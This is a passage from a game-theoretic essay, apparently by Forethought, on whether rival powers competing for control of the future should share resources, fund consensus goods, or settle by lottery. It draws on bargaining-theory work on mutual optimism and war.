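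The two movements might still accept a mixture. Suppose the ecologists run 35% of all habitats as they wish, and the compromise applies to the other 65%. The welfarists get 0.65 × 60 = 39, which is better than the 30 they could expect from the contest. The ecologists get the same 39 from the compromise and 35 from their own habitats. Their total of 74 is better than the 70 they could expect from the contest.

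With linear values, if h is above one half, some such mixture is better for both sides than gambling at any odds short of certainty. When each side uses resources only for its own good, the fractions the two sides achieve add up to 1, whether they divide the resources or gamble for them. A hybrid raises the sum to 2h, and the sides can shift resources towards the stronger one until both are better off. The hybrid doesn't have to serve both equally well. One that gives A 90% of its maximum and B 30% can be part of a good deal, because the figures add up to more than 100%.

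The gain is limited, however. At even odds, each linear side already expects half of its maximum from gambling, so a hybrid can at most double that. Forethought notes that even a hybrid worth 99.999% of the maximum to both parties gives only a twofold gain. When the odds are uneven, the weaker side can gain by a larger factor. A side with a 10% chance could get up to ten times what it expects from gambling, while its rival could gain at most 11%.

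With more parties, a hybrid good can bring larger gains, but good hybrids are harder to find. If a hundred equal rivals compete, each can expect only 1% of its maximum, so a hybrid worth 5% of the maximum to each would make them all five times better off. To make them all a hundred times better off, a hybrid would have to be almost perfect by the standards of a hundred different value systems. Forethought doubts that such a good would usually exist.

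Better technology may also make hybrids less attractive. Today, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfying desires agree on many improvements, such as curing diseases. But Forethought argues that their ideals would diverge as people became able to design minds precisely. The most pleasurable life might be one of uniform bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy. Since h compares a hybrid with the best each side could achieve alone, h can fall even while the hybrid improves.

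Similar views can be harder to combine than views that have little in common. Forethought imagines two people who both think worship is what matters but who worship different gods. No act of worship can honour both gods in the way each person wants, so every temple to one god is a loss for the other god's worshipper. Either worshipper could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist, perhaps by holding services in a forest the environmentalist wants to protect.

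The same problem could divide two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters. To build the best possible future, they would also have to agree on which experiences are most pleasurable and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If they disagree, each may think that filling a galaxy with the minds the other prefers would be nearly worthless. They would want the same resources because they share a theory, but they would disagree about how to use them.

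### Goods that everyone values a little

A consensus good is something people value no matter who pays for it, although each may care much more about a private project. Providing one avoids the need to satisfy everyone's main aim at once. Forethought calls these moral public goods, and its examples include poverty relief, art and scientific inquiry. In the far future, the consensus good might be new civilisations full of happy people, while the private good might be simulated copies of oneself.

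Suppose N equal parties have linear values, and each values a unit of the consensus good at m times a unit of its own private good, where m is less than 1. Nobody values anyone else's private good. If R is the total amount of resources, then

- dividing the resources and spending them privately is worth R/N to each party,
- gambling for everything is also worth R/N on average, because a winner acting alone would spend it all privately,
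- spending everything on the consensus good is worth mR to each party.

Joint funding therefore beats both alternatives when

m > 1/N.

If N people all switch from their private goods to a consensus good that each values m times as much per unit, each ends up mN times better off. In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy and value their private good a thousand times as much as the consensus good, so m is one in a thousand. If they all switch, each person values every unit a thousandth as much but gets a million times as many units that count, so everyone ends up a thousand times better off.

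Two powers that each act as a single party would gain from funding a consensus good together only if m were above one half. The consensus good then works like a hybrid with h equal to m, and it can at most double each side's value. Forethought thinks people may plausibly value private goods thousands or even millions of times as much as consensus goods. At such ratios, two rulers with linear values would gain nothing from funding a consensus good together.

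A larger example combines consensus goods with ordinary diminishing returns. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them and can buy basic goods, private goods or the consensus good. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x and y are the amounts spent on that person's basic and private goods, and g is the total that everyone spends on the consensus good. The first three columns of figures below are Forethought's, and the last follows from the formula. For the single ruler, it assumes that everyone has an equal chance of becoming the ruler and that the losers get nothing else.

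| Who controls the resources | Basic goods | Private goods | Consensus good | Expected utility per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 250 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basic goods, because beyond that point another dollar is worth more when spent on private goods. With coordination, everyone contributes together, so each extra dollar per person adds $10 billion to the consensus good. Each person's dollar is then worth 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on private goods, so people stop buying private goods and cut their basic spending to $100.

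In this example, dividing the money equally raises expected utility only from the gamble's 250 to 260, because everyone can then afford basic goods. Agreeing to fund the consensus good adds another 245. Nearly all of the gain comes from agreeing how to use the resources, and a settlement that only assigned each person a share would not capture that gain.

### When the winner is a large group

The comparison changes if the winner is a large group rather than a single ruler. Suppose a group of n people seizes everything and can coordinate internally. It faces the same choice the whole population did, and will fund the consensus good if m is greater than 1/n. If m is 1/1,000, a winning group of 500 would spend everything on private goods, while a group of 5,000 would fund the consensus good, which the losers would value as much as the winners did.

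For two large groups like these, settling and gambling are again equally good, because both produce the same consensus good. The argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer sharing to a takeover by a few hundred people, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to victory by a large democracy whose citizens have diverse private aims.

That changes if the members of each group share a good that outsiders don't value. Forethought describes nationalists who value benefits to their own nation at a hundredth of their private good and a worldwide consensus good at a ten-thousandth. Their nation has 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people. Working with their compatriots on the national good multiplies the value of each contribution by 10 million, while working with everyone on the worldwide good multiplies it by only 1 million. The nationalists would prefer the national project, so a rival nation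 would still have a lot to lose from their victory.

Even a single ruler might fund consensus goods if persuaded by Treutlein's point that our choices are evidence about those of similar agents elsewhere. If the ruler supports a good that all these agents value, the others will probably support it too. Forethought argues that this could provide an enormous multiplier even if one person controls everything on Earth. The effect would depend on how closely the agents' decisions are linked and on whether the ruler accepts this reasoning. If the ruler did, the parties would have less to fear from losing a contest for control, which would weaken this reason for settling beforehand.

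### The free-rider problem

Each person would like to keep using their own resources for private projects while everyone else contributes to the consensus good. In the million-person example, one person who withdraws a galaxy from the agreement loses only a millionth of the consensus good and gains a galaxy of private goods. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not without that assurance.

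Governments usually solve the problem through taxes. A voluntary alternative is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal voids the contract if it requires everyone's signature, but if it requires only 90%, each person may hope that enough others will sign without them.

Forethought modelled a 90% contract and found that it often fails even when success would benefit everyone:

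| Number of people | Value of the consensus good relative to private goods (m) | Chance that enough people sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.001% |

In the last case, each signatory would get $900 of value for every $1 paid if the contract succeeded. The contract still almost always fails, because any one signature is so unlikely to decide the result.

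Forethought examined other voluntary schemes and found similar weaknesses. Paying people a small sum if the contract fails, for instance, gives no incentive to sign to those who expect it to succeed without them. People who can use advanced technology to change their own values might stop caring about the consensus good before anyone asks them to contribute. The organisers would then leave them out of the deal, and they would get for free something their original values favoured. If everyone did this, nobody would fund the good. Forethought currently favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a small number of them, that can tax people for goods they vote for.

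Two powers can largely avoid free-riding, since either can make its contribution conditional on the other's. But a deal is worthwhile for them only if each values the consensus good more than half as much as its private aims. Among millions of parties, a much weaker shared concern is enough, but one party's refusal makes little difference, so each is tempted to free-ride. The largest potential gains are therefore the hardest to secure by voluntary agreement.

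### Where the result depends on the utility function

Some people may not spend more on the consensus good when it becomes a better bargain. Forethought notes that people today often seem to give a fairly fixed share of their resources to moral causes and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If everyone always spent 10% on consensus goods, the total would be 10% with or without coordination, and whether one ruler or a billion people controlled the resources.

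Diminishing returns create a different problem when people divide the resources but fail to coordinate. A ruler who owns everything soon runs out of valuable private uses and turns to the consensus good, while many people with small shares still have private wants to satisfy. For example, suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is private spending and g is total spending on the consensus good. With 100 people, the share of all resources that goes to the consensus good is:

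| One ruler | Equal shares, no coordination | Equal shares, with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 50% |

Concentrated power can even produce more of the consensus good than a coordinated population does. Forethought considers people who each want 1 unit of private goods and no more. A unit of the consensus good is worth k to each of them. If there are N people and kN is less than 1, they will all satisfy their private wants before funding the consensus good together. With 10,000 units of resources, 5,000 people and k equal to 0.0001, they spend 5,000 units on the consensus good. A single ruler would keep 1 unit and spend the other 9,999 on it.

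Even so, each of the 5,000 people should prefer sharing beforehand. An equal share gives each person 1 from private goods and 0.5 from the consensus good. A gamble to become the ruler is worth only about 1.0, nearly all of it from the consensus good. In general, sharing is better by

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − kN),

which is positive whenever kN is less than 1. The parties should therefore still choose the settlement, although someone who cared only about the consensus good would prefer to see one of them win everything.

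## What each side must believe about its chances

Two rivals can fail to agree on a division just because they disagree about who would win without one. Their beliefs are consistent if their estimates of their own chances add up to 100%, and correct if the estimates match the real odds. Correct beliefs are always consistent, but two rivals can also agree on the odds and both be wrong, as when A and B think the odds are even but A would win 90% of the time. Under mutual optimism, the estimates add up to more than 100%, so at least one rival must be too confident. For example, if each thinks it has a 70% chance, the total is 140%.

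Ex ante dominance doesn't require the sides' beliefs to be consistent or correct, because each side judges the settlement by its own beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs can still prevent a deal, and consistent but incorrect beliefs can lead a side to accept a deal it would have refused if it had known the odds.

### How much optimism a deal can survive

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own chance at b. If both are linear and risk-neutral, and fighting destroys a fraction k of the prize, a contest for 100 units is worth 100a(1 − k) to A and 100b(1 − k) to B. Some division is better for both when these add up to less than 100, so the condition is

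(a + b) × (1 − k) < 1.

If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125%. If each side is 60% confident, each expects fighting to yield 48% of the original prize, so both will accept an even split. If each is 65% confident, each wants at least 52%, and no division satisfies both. When the only large cost of fighting is a 1% chance of extinction, the estimates must add up to less than about 101%, so slight overconfidence can rule out a deal.

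With diminishing returns, both sides can overestimate their chances by much more and still reach a deal. With square-root utility and no damage from fighting, the contest is worth 100a² units to A and 100b² to B. If both sides are 70% confident, each needs just over 49 units, so they can still settle, but only on a nearly even split. Two sides with linear utility and the same beliefs would together demand 140 units, more than the 100 available. The table shows how confident two equally optimistic sides can be before a deal becomes impossible. The last row uses the US–China model, in which the loser keeps one of 10,000 units.

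| How both sides value resources | Fighting destroys nothing | Fighting destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50% | 62.5% |
| By the square root | 71% | 79% |
| By the logarithm | 92% | 95% |

There is less room for combined overconfidence when one side is much more confident than the other. If both sides have square-root utility and A is 90% sure of winning, they can both prefer a negotiated split to the gamble only if B puts its own chance below about 44%, so the two estimates can add up to only about 134%.

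The sides may also disagree about how much fighting would destroy. Suppose two linear sides are dividing a prize of 100 units and both think the odds are even, but A expects fighting to destroy nothing and B expects it to destroy a fifth of the prize. A needs at least 50 units to accept a deal and B needs at least 40, which leaves a surplus of 10.

Pessimism makes agreement easier. When fighting carries no losses for either side and both value the future in proportion to their share of it, two sides that each think they have a 45% chance of winning will both prefer an even split to fighting. But if they knew the real odds, at least one of them would see no gain in an even split.

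### When both sides make the same mistake

Suppose both sides think the odds are even and agree to split 100 units equally, although A would have won all of them 90% of the time. If A values every unit equally and fighting would have used up or destroyed nothing, A has traded a contest worth 90 units for a guaranteed 50, and B has received 50 instead of a contest worth 10. The mistake moves 40 units of expected value from A to B without reducing the total.

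With square-root utility, the contest is actually worth 81 units to A, so the deal is still a bad one for A. In the US–China model, however, a power with a 90% chance of winning would accept half the prize even if it knew its true odds. Steeply diminishing returns therefore protect a side from the consequences of misjudging its odds, although it might have bargained for a larger share had it known them.

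The possibility of such a mistake is not by itself a reason for A to refuse. If A thinks its real chance is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, its estimate should be 50%, and an even split still gives it as much as it expects from competing. But A has a reason to investigate secretly before signing. If it learns that its chance is 90%, it can compete for an expected 90 units, and if it learns that its chance is 10%, it can accept the split and get 50. That averages 70 units, 20 more than signing without investigating. B should therefore be suspicious of a rival that has studied the odds closely and still wants an even split.

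Agreement about the odds is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. A person who has drawn a white ball will assume the other drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both give this answer, both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even. They agree, and each has reasoned correctly from what they saw, but both are wrong. They would correct the mistake if they heard each other's answers.

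A shared mistake about damage can be worse than one about the odds, because it can waste resources. Two sides that value resources linearly and wrongly believe fighting is harmless will see no difference between a proportional split and a contest. If the contest has a 10% chance of killing everyone, they lose a tenth of the future in expectation by choosing it.

### Why rivals disagree about the odds

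Fearon considers three explanations for why two states might both expect to do well in a war. Leaders may be biased, for example by nationalist stories about the courage of their soldiers. War is so complex that analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. And each state may know things about its own forces, plans or allies that the other doesn't.

If both states are fully rational in Fearon's strict sense, only private information can explain why they disagree about their chances of winning. Fearon follows Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. But private information can't be the whole explanation, because the two states could share what they know, agree on the odds and avoid the losses of war.

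Each side has reasons to mislead the other. A state can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may also hide its strength, because an enemy that knows its plans can prepare for them. A state's claims about its strength or resolve therefore carry little information. If A would demand less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn to ignore it.

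To be believed, a strong state has to do something a weaker one would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on a threat. Many of these actions increase the risk of war. In July 1914 Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this secrecy may have delayed a clear British warning until it was hard for Germany and Austria to back down.

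Before their war in 1904, for example, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and knew more than Russia did about the Japanese army's recent reforms. Japan offered compromises several times, but Russia saw no need for large concessions to a weaker power. If "almost certain" means 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%. Two sides with these beliefs, each valuing a share in proportion to its size, could have settled only if they expected war to destroy at least 31% of the prize.

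A race to build AGI could produce the same problem. A developer with a secret breakthrough may be unable to prove it without showing its rival how to copy it, and a developer without one has an incentive to hint that it has.

Rivals may also start from different assumptions. People usually learn the odds of an event by seeing many similar events, but nobody has seen a contest for the whole future. Two careful analysts with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a short lead in AI would be decisive.

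Overconfidence adds to these difficulties. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), an article on war, reviews evidence that most people exaggerate their abilities and their control over events, and suggests that groups and states may make these biases worse. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman also simulated conflict between states to study why overconfidence might persist even though it leads to more frequent fighting and heavier losses. They argue that it can strengthen resolve, help a state bluff, and lead it to take risks that bring a net gain despite some failures. If so, the leaders who reach the final stages of a contest may be more overconfident than average, because overconfidence helped them get there.

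*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. It also notes that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors. Training would help most where bias causes the disagreement, and much less where well-calibrated officials disagree because they have seen different secret information.

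### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

A well-informed rival's willingness to fight is evidence about the odds. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism can't lead rational opponents to war if they take this evidence into account.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then decide whether to play a contest, which takes place only if both agree. The player with the higher number gains 1 point and the other loses 1, while a tie scores nothing. Each player also loses a small amount for playing, whatever the result.

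If Alice ignores what she can infer from Bob's agreement, she should play whenever she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob will reason the same way and agree only if he has at least a 4. Alice therefore can't win with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob will also refuse with a 4, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only the case where both players have a 6, and then they will tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

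Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. Suppose both states start with the same assumptions, and either can prevent war by choosing a settlement. In every situation where war breaks out, both states must expect more from war, after subtracting its cost, than from the settlement. The same must then be true on average across all those situations. But the two states' average chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their average shares under the settlement. Since war also has a cost, they can't both expect to gain on average. The result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news or fail to notice what an absence of news implies.

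The proof requires the states to start from the same assumptions. If they don't, both can understand each other perfectly and still prefer to fight, as Fey and Ramsay acknowledge. This exception may be especially important in a contest without precedent.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, also object to letting either state choose a settlement, because one side could then impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their preferred model, one state makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war.

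Suppose A makes the offer, and B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Only B knows which it is. The prize is 100 units, and each side loses 5 units if they fight. A strong B will accept 65 units or more, and a weak B will accept 25. If A offers 65, it keeps 35 for certain. If it offers 25, it keeps 75 when B is weak, but a strong B will fight, and the war is worth only 25 to A. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 50 units on average, so A makes it and runs a 50% risk of war. The low offer is better unless A is at least 80% sure that B is strong.

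If each side loses only half a unit by fighting, A will take this risk unless it is about 98% sure that B is strong. This case is closer to that of sides that value resources linearly and are competing for the cosmos.

Fey and Ramsay reply that such a war is not due to mutual optimism. When B refuses the low offer, A realises that B is strong and would now offer more, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. In their analogy, the two states have a telephone line on the eve of war, and at least one side would always want to call with a proposal that the other would accept. However, if a refusal always led to a better offer, a weak B would refuse as well. A would then learn nothing from the refusal and might stop raising its offers.

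The dispute is partly about what to call these wars. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for one. But their paper *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) shows that if states are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every bargaining procedure that lets either side walk away still carries some risk of war. If they are instead uncertain about each other's costs, some procedures can avoid war entirely. Linear rivals for the cosmos are again in the worse position, since they may know little about each other's strength and see the costs of fighting as small.

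### Agreements that bet on the disagreement

Two sides with different beliefs may still find an agreement they both like if their shares aren't fixed. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as rival nations, that know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and build one machine to act for both. Critch proves that the parties will usually miss a deal both would prefer unless the machine gives more weight over time to whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

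In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points.

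The rule behind this result is

new weight = old weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores only 20. A machine that kept the weights equal would always halve the cake, and both parties would expect less utility. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximizes the weighted sum of utilities that Harsanyi proposed.

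How much the parties bet depends on how fast their returns diminish. Alice and Bob would still halve the cake if each were 60% confident of winning, because 0.6 × 30 is less than 20. If both had linear utility, they would stake everything over even a tiny disagreement. With logarithmic utility, equal starting weights and 90% confidence each, the better predictor would get 90% of the cake and the other person would get 10%. Each would value this bet as much as a guaranteed 72% of the cake.

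A bet of this kind could also replace a fight. Suppose two sides value shares of a 100-unit prize linearly, each is 70% confident of winning, and fighting would destroy 20% of the prize. Each expects 56 units from fighting, so their mutual optimism rules out any fixed division. They could still agree to a peaceful trial that would identify the side that would have won, and give that side everything. Each would expect 70 units from this agreement. Even if the winner received 80 units and the loser 20, each would expect 62, which is more than the 56 from fighting.

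Both sides must trust the trial, which could be a supervised comparison of their AI systems. It might be hard to design, and it could reveal secrets that help a rival catch up. The losing side might also break its word, although if the trial is reliable, that side will have just learned that it would probably lose a fight.

Critch lists several unsolved problems with his proposal. The rule doesn't guarantee each party as much as that party could get by refusing to cooperate, and a party might exaggerate its alternatives or lie about its beliefs to gain influence. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she may prefer to give up some control in return for that information. The agreement would also give more influence to parties that forecast well, whether or not their aims were better. A group with admirable values but a poor understanding of the world could gladly agree to it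 and lose nearly all its influence.

### Whether a shared preference for gambling counts

When both sides prefer to fight because each expects to win, their agreement may not justify letting them fight. The usual argument for letting them is the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone affected prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that this principle loses its force when people agree for incompatible reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his life and work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

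Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end an old way of life they dislike. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone prefers to build the bridge, but if either group is right about the consequences, the other will regret it. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build it.

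A contest between two overconfident rivals has the same structure. Each wants to rule and thinks it is the stronger side, so both favor letting the stronger side take everything. Mongin's argument does not assume that either rival is irrational. It removes one reason for the outsider to allow the fight, but it does not show that the outsider should prefer a settlement. Any case for a settlement has to rest on something else, such as the damage that fighting would do.

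Rivals with different values will nearly always agree to things for different reasons, so a useful test must separate differences in values from differences in beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, do this with two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob swap fruit because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds, and Bill thinks it is one-third. The two trades are mathematically identical, but only the bet requires at least one person to be wrong about the price of oil.

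Under their proposal, one option improves on another only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it if they all shared some single set of probabilities. They don't have to believe those probabilities. For example, a cautious founder who thinks her company has a 90% chance of success can share the risk with an investor who thinks the chance is 30%, because both would also want the deal if they agreed on 90%. The oil bet fails this test because no single probability makes both Ann and Bill expect to gain.

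If both sides value resources linearly or with diminishing returns, they cannot agree on the odds and both prefer a winner-take-all contest to an even split. With linear values and no damage from fighting, each side would need a better than 50% chance of winning to prefer the contest. With square-root utility, each would need more than about 71%. Both sides could prefer the contest at the same odds only if value grows faster than resources.

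Critch's cake agreement fails against an even split for the same reason. Alice prefers the bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. But the peaceful trial passes when the alternative is a destructive fight. Both sides prefer the trial by their own estimates, and would also prefer it if they agreed the odds were even, because the side that would have won the fight still wins, without destroying a fifth of the prize. A mediator who can't persuade two overconfident rivals to accept equal shares could therefore recommend a trial without endorsing either side's optimism.

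Some settlements also fail the test. If fighting would destroy nothing and two linear sides each think they have a 45% chance of winning, both prefer an even split. But their real chances can't both be below 50%, so the settlement depends on contradictory beliefs, just as a fight between two optimists does. If fighting would destroy part of the prize, or if both sides had diminishing returns, both would prefer the even split at even odds, and the settlement would pass.

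Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the new option whichever person's beliefs are used to evaluate it. Suppose two sides, A and B, value shares of a 100-unit prize linearly, each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 10% of the prize. An even split passes the looser test because it gives each side 50 units, while the contest at even odds is worth 45. But if A is right, B has a 60% chance of winning and the contest is worth 54 units to B, so the split fails the stricter test. Someone who uses the stricter test would want to correct B's pessimism before B signs.

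Both tests are easiest to apply when each side has a definite estimate of its chances. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't reason with exact probabilities. Governments in a race for AGI may be in that position. A leader who thinks the chance of winning is between 30% and 80% might reasonably want a guaranteed share, even if they can't name the odds that justify it.

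## Values that favour the gamble

If each side values half of the future less than an even chance of having all of it, both can be right to refuse a share, even if they know the odds exactly and trust each other to keep a bargain.

### Increasing returns

A side has increasing returns if each extra unit of resources adds more value than the one before. If value grows as the square of resources, half the prize provides only a quarter of the value of winning. If two such rivals have even odds of winning all 100 units, each needs at least 70.7 units to do as well as it would by gambling, so no division can satisfy both.

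They should share only if fighting would be very destructive. If it destroys a fraction k of the prize, each side's certainty equivalent is 70.7 × (1 − k) units, which is below 50 only when k is more than about 29%. For linear sides, any loss at all would be enough. If value grows as resources raised to some other power n, two equal rivals should share when

k > 1 − 2^(1/n − 1).

The threshold is 21% when n is 1.5 and 37% when n is 3. It never reaches 50%, because a fight that destroys half the prize leaves the winner with the same 50 units it could have had for certain.

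Mildly increasing returns may therefore leave room for a deal. In the example from *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, no division was acceptable to both nations when each valued its share at the square of its size. With a power of 1.5 instead, the nation with a 40% chance of winning would accept as little as 34% of the prize and its rival as little as 54%, which leaves about 12% to share.

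More lopsided odds make agreement easier for sides with increasing returns, but shrink the surplus from a deal for sides with diminishing returns. With squared values and a prize of 100 units, the two sides' demands add up to 141 units at even odds, 134 when one side has an 80% chance of winning, and 109 when it has a 99% chance. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, equally matched rivals would still do better to fight, but they could settle once the favourite's chance passed about 91%.

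A deal is still possible when only one side has increasing returns. If A values resources by the square and B by the square root, A needs 70.7 of 100 units to match an even-odds gamble, and B needs 25. Both gain from any division that gives A between 71 and 75.

Fearon assumed that states do not have values like A's. He compared a leader with such values to a compulsive gambler, who could be expected to keep betting until he lost the state. He thought few leaders had been like this, with Hitler a possible exception. A ruler who staked everything on each of ten fair coin flips would have less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving them all. But a contest for the whole future is a single bet, and a side might favour it without being reckless about anything else.

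Rivalry for status could produce such values. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. If the size of the lead is what counts, value is linear in the share, so sharing and gambling are equally good. If only being ahead counts, no division can put both sides ahead, so they cannot both prefer a division to an even gamble. The same problem arises if each side has a project that needs 60 of the 100 units, because no division can supply both. If each project needs only 40 units, a division can supply both, even if 39 units would be worthless to either side.

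### Prizes that lose their value when divided

An indivisible prize is the extreme case of increasing returns. For example, followers of a religion might require the worship of their own god and count any rival worship, anywhere, as total failure. Controlling 99 out of 100 galaxies would be worth nothing to them if anyone in the last one worshipped another god. Two such groups would each refuse any division, even with only a 1% chance of winning everything.

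Fearon doubted that many real prizes are like this. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that concedes one can gain on another or accept payment. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Fearon thought that states that treat a prize as indivisible usually do so because of politics and custom. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Spain could hardly have been governed that way. Nationalism later made it harder for leaders to trade territory as earlier rulers had. The leaders of a creed might likewise be willing to accept a compromise but unable to persuade their followers to accept it.

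Compensation is harder to arrange when the sides are competing for everything, because it has to come out of what they are competing for. Suppose two sides with linear values both want Earth, which they can't divide. Each values Earth at 40 and the rest of the future, which they can divide freely, at 60. If A takes Earth and a part of the rest worth 10, each side gets 50, the same as an even chance of everything. But if each values Earth at 70 and the rest at 30, the side without Earth can get at most 30, which is less than the 50 it expects from the gamble. They could then toss a coin for Earth and give the loser everything else, which is worth 50 to each on average.

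A trade also requires that the side giving way wants something else. Suppose only A holds the jealous creed, while B values each unit of resources at 1 with its own temples and at 0.8 without them. B could give up its temples and keep almost every galaxy, which is worth nearly 80 to B, compared with 50 from an even gamble. A would get everything it wants. The dispute looked indivisible only because both sides treated worship and ownership as one issue. If B's creed mirrors A's, no such trade exists.

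### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Rivals who can't share the prize can still negotiate an agreed lottery, in which both sides accept a draw in advance and the winner takes the whole prize without a fight. The table gives each option's value to each side at even odds, as a percentage of the value of certain victory. It assumes that a fight has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that each side regards extinction and defeat as equally worthless.

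| How both sides value resources | Even split | Agreed lottery | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the square root | 71% | 50% | 45% |
| In proportion | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| By the square | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| All or nothing | 0% | 50% | 45% |

The lottery beats the fight in every row, whatever the shape of the value curve, because it offers each side the same victory without the 10% chance that nobody wins. A side that is cautious in Buchak's sense would also prefer the lottery to the fight, since it gives a higher chance of winning. Cautious sides would rather share, but for the sides in the last two rows, a lottery is the only peaceful option better than fighting.

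The lottery can give the two sides unequal odds. If A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would kill everyone with probability k, A should accept any draw that gives it more than a p(1 − k) chance of winning. B should accept any that gives it more than (1 − p)(1 − k). These minimums add up to 1 − k, so odds acceptable to both sides exist whenever k is above zero. In effect, the sides bargain over chances of winning as two sides with linear values would bargain over galaxies.

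In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), the computer scientists Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed coin-flip deals for software agents whose designers want different things. An agent in their model either fully achieves its goal or fails. For example, one agent may want a white block on top of a black one while the other wants the black block on top. They can negotiate the weighting of a coin, flip it, and let the winner arrange the blocks.

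Under the Nash bargaining solution, the coin is always fair, however much more one agent cares than the other. If A wins the toss with probability p, the product of the agents' gains is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half. This result depends on the model's assumption that the blocks stay where they are if talks fail, so neither agent has a stronger fallback. If rivals can fight instead, the stronger one has a better fallback. For example, if A would win a fight 80% of the time and fighting carries a 10% risk of extinction, the same rule gives A a 77% chance of winning the toss and B a 23% chance.

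Rivals can also cooperate before the draw. In another example, both agents want a stack of two blocks reversed, but they disagree about where a third block should go. Doing the whole job alone would take either agent 10 units of effort, and success is worth only 8, so neither would attempt it. Together they can reverse the stack with 2 units of effort each and then toss a coin, and the winner uses another 2 to place the third block. Each agent's expected gain is ½ × (8 − 2) − 2 = 1. Two powers racing for AGI could similarly work together to make it safe before drawing lots for control of it.

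Agents should sometimes prefer a coin toss even when a plan could satisfy them both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a case in which each goal is worth 26 units of work to its agent, but achieving both would take each agent 24 units on average, for a gain of 2. If they do only the shared work, which takes 4 units each, and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to finish, which takes the winner another 10, each can expect a gain of ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4.

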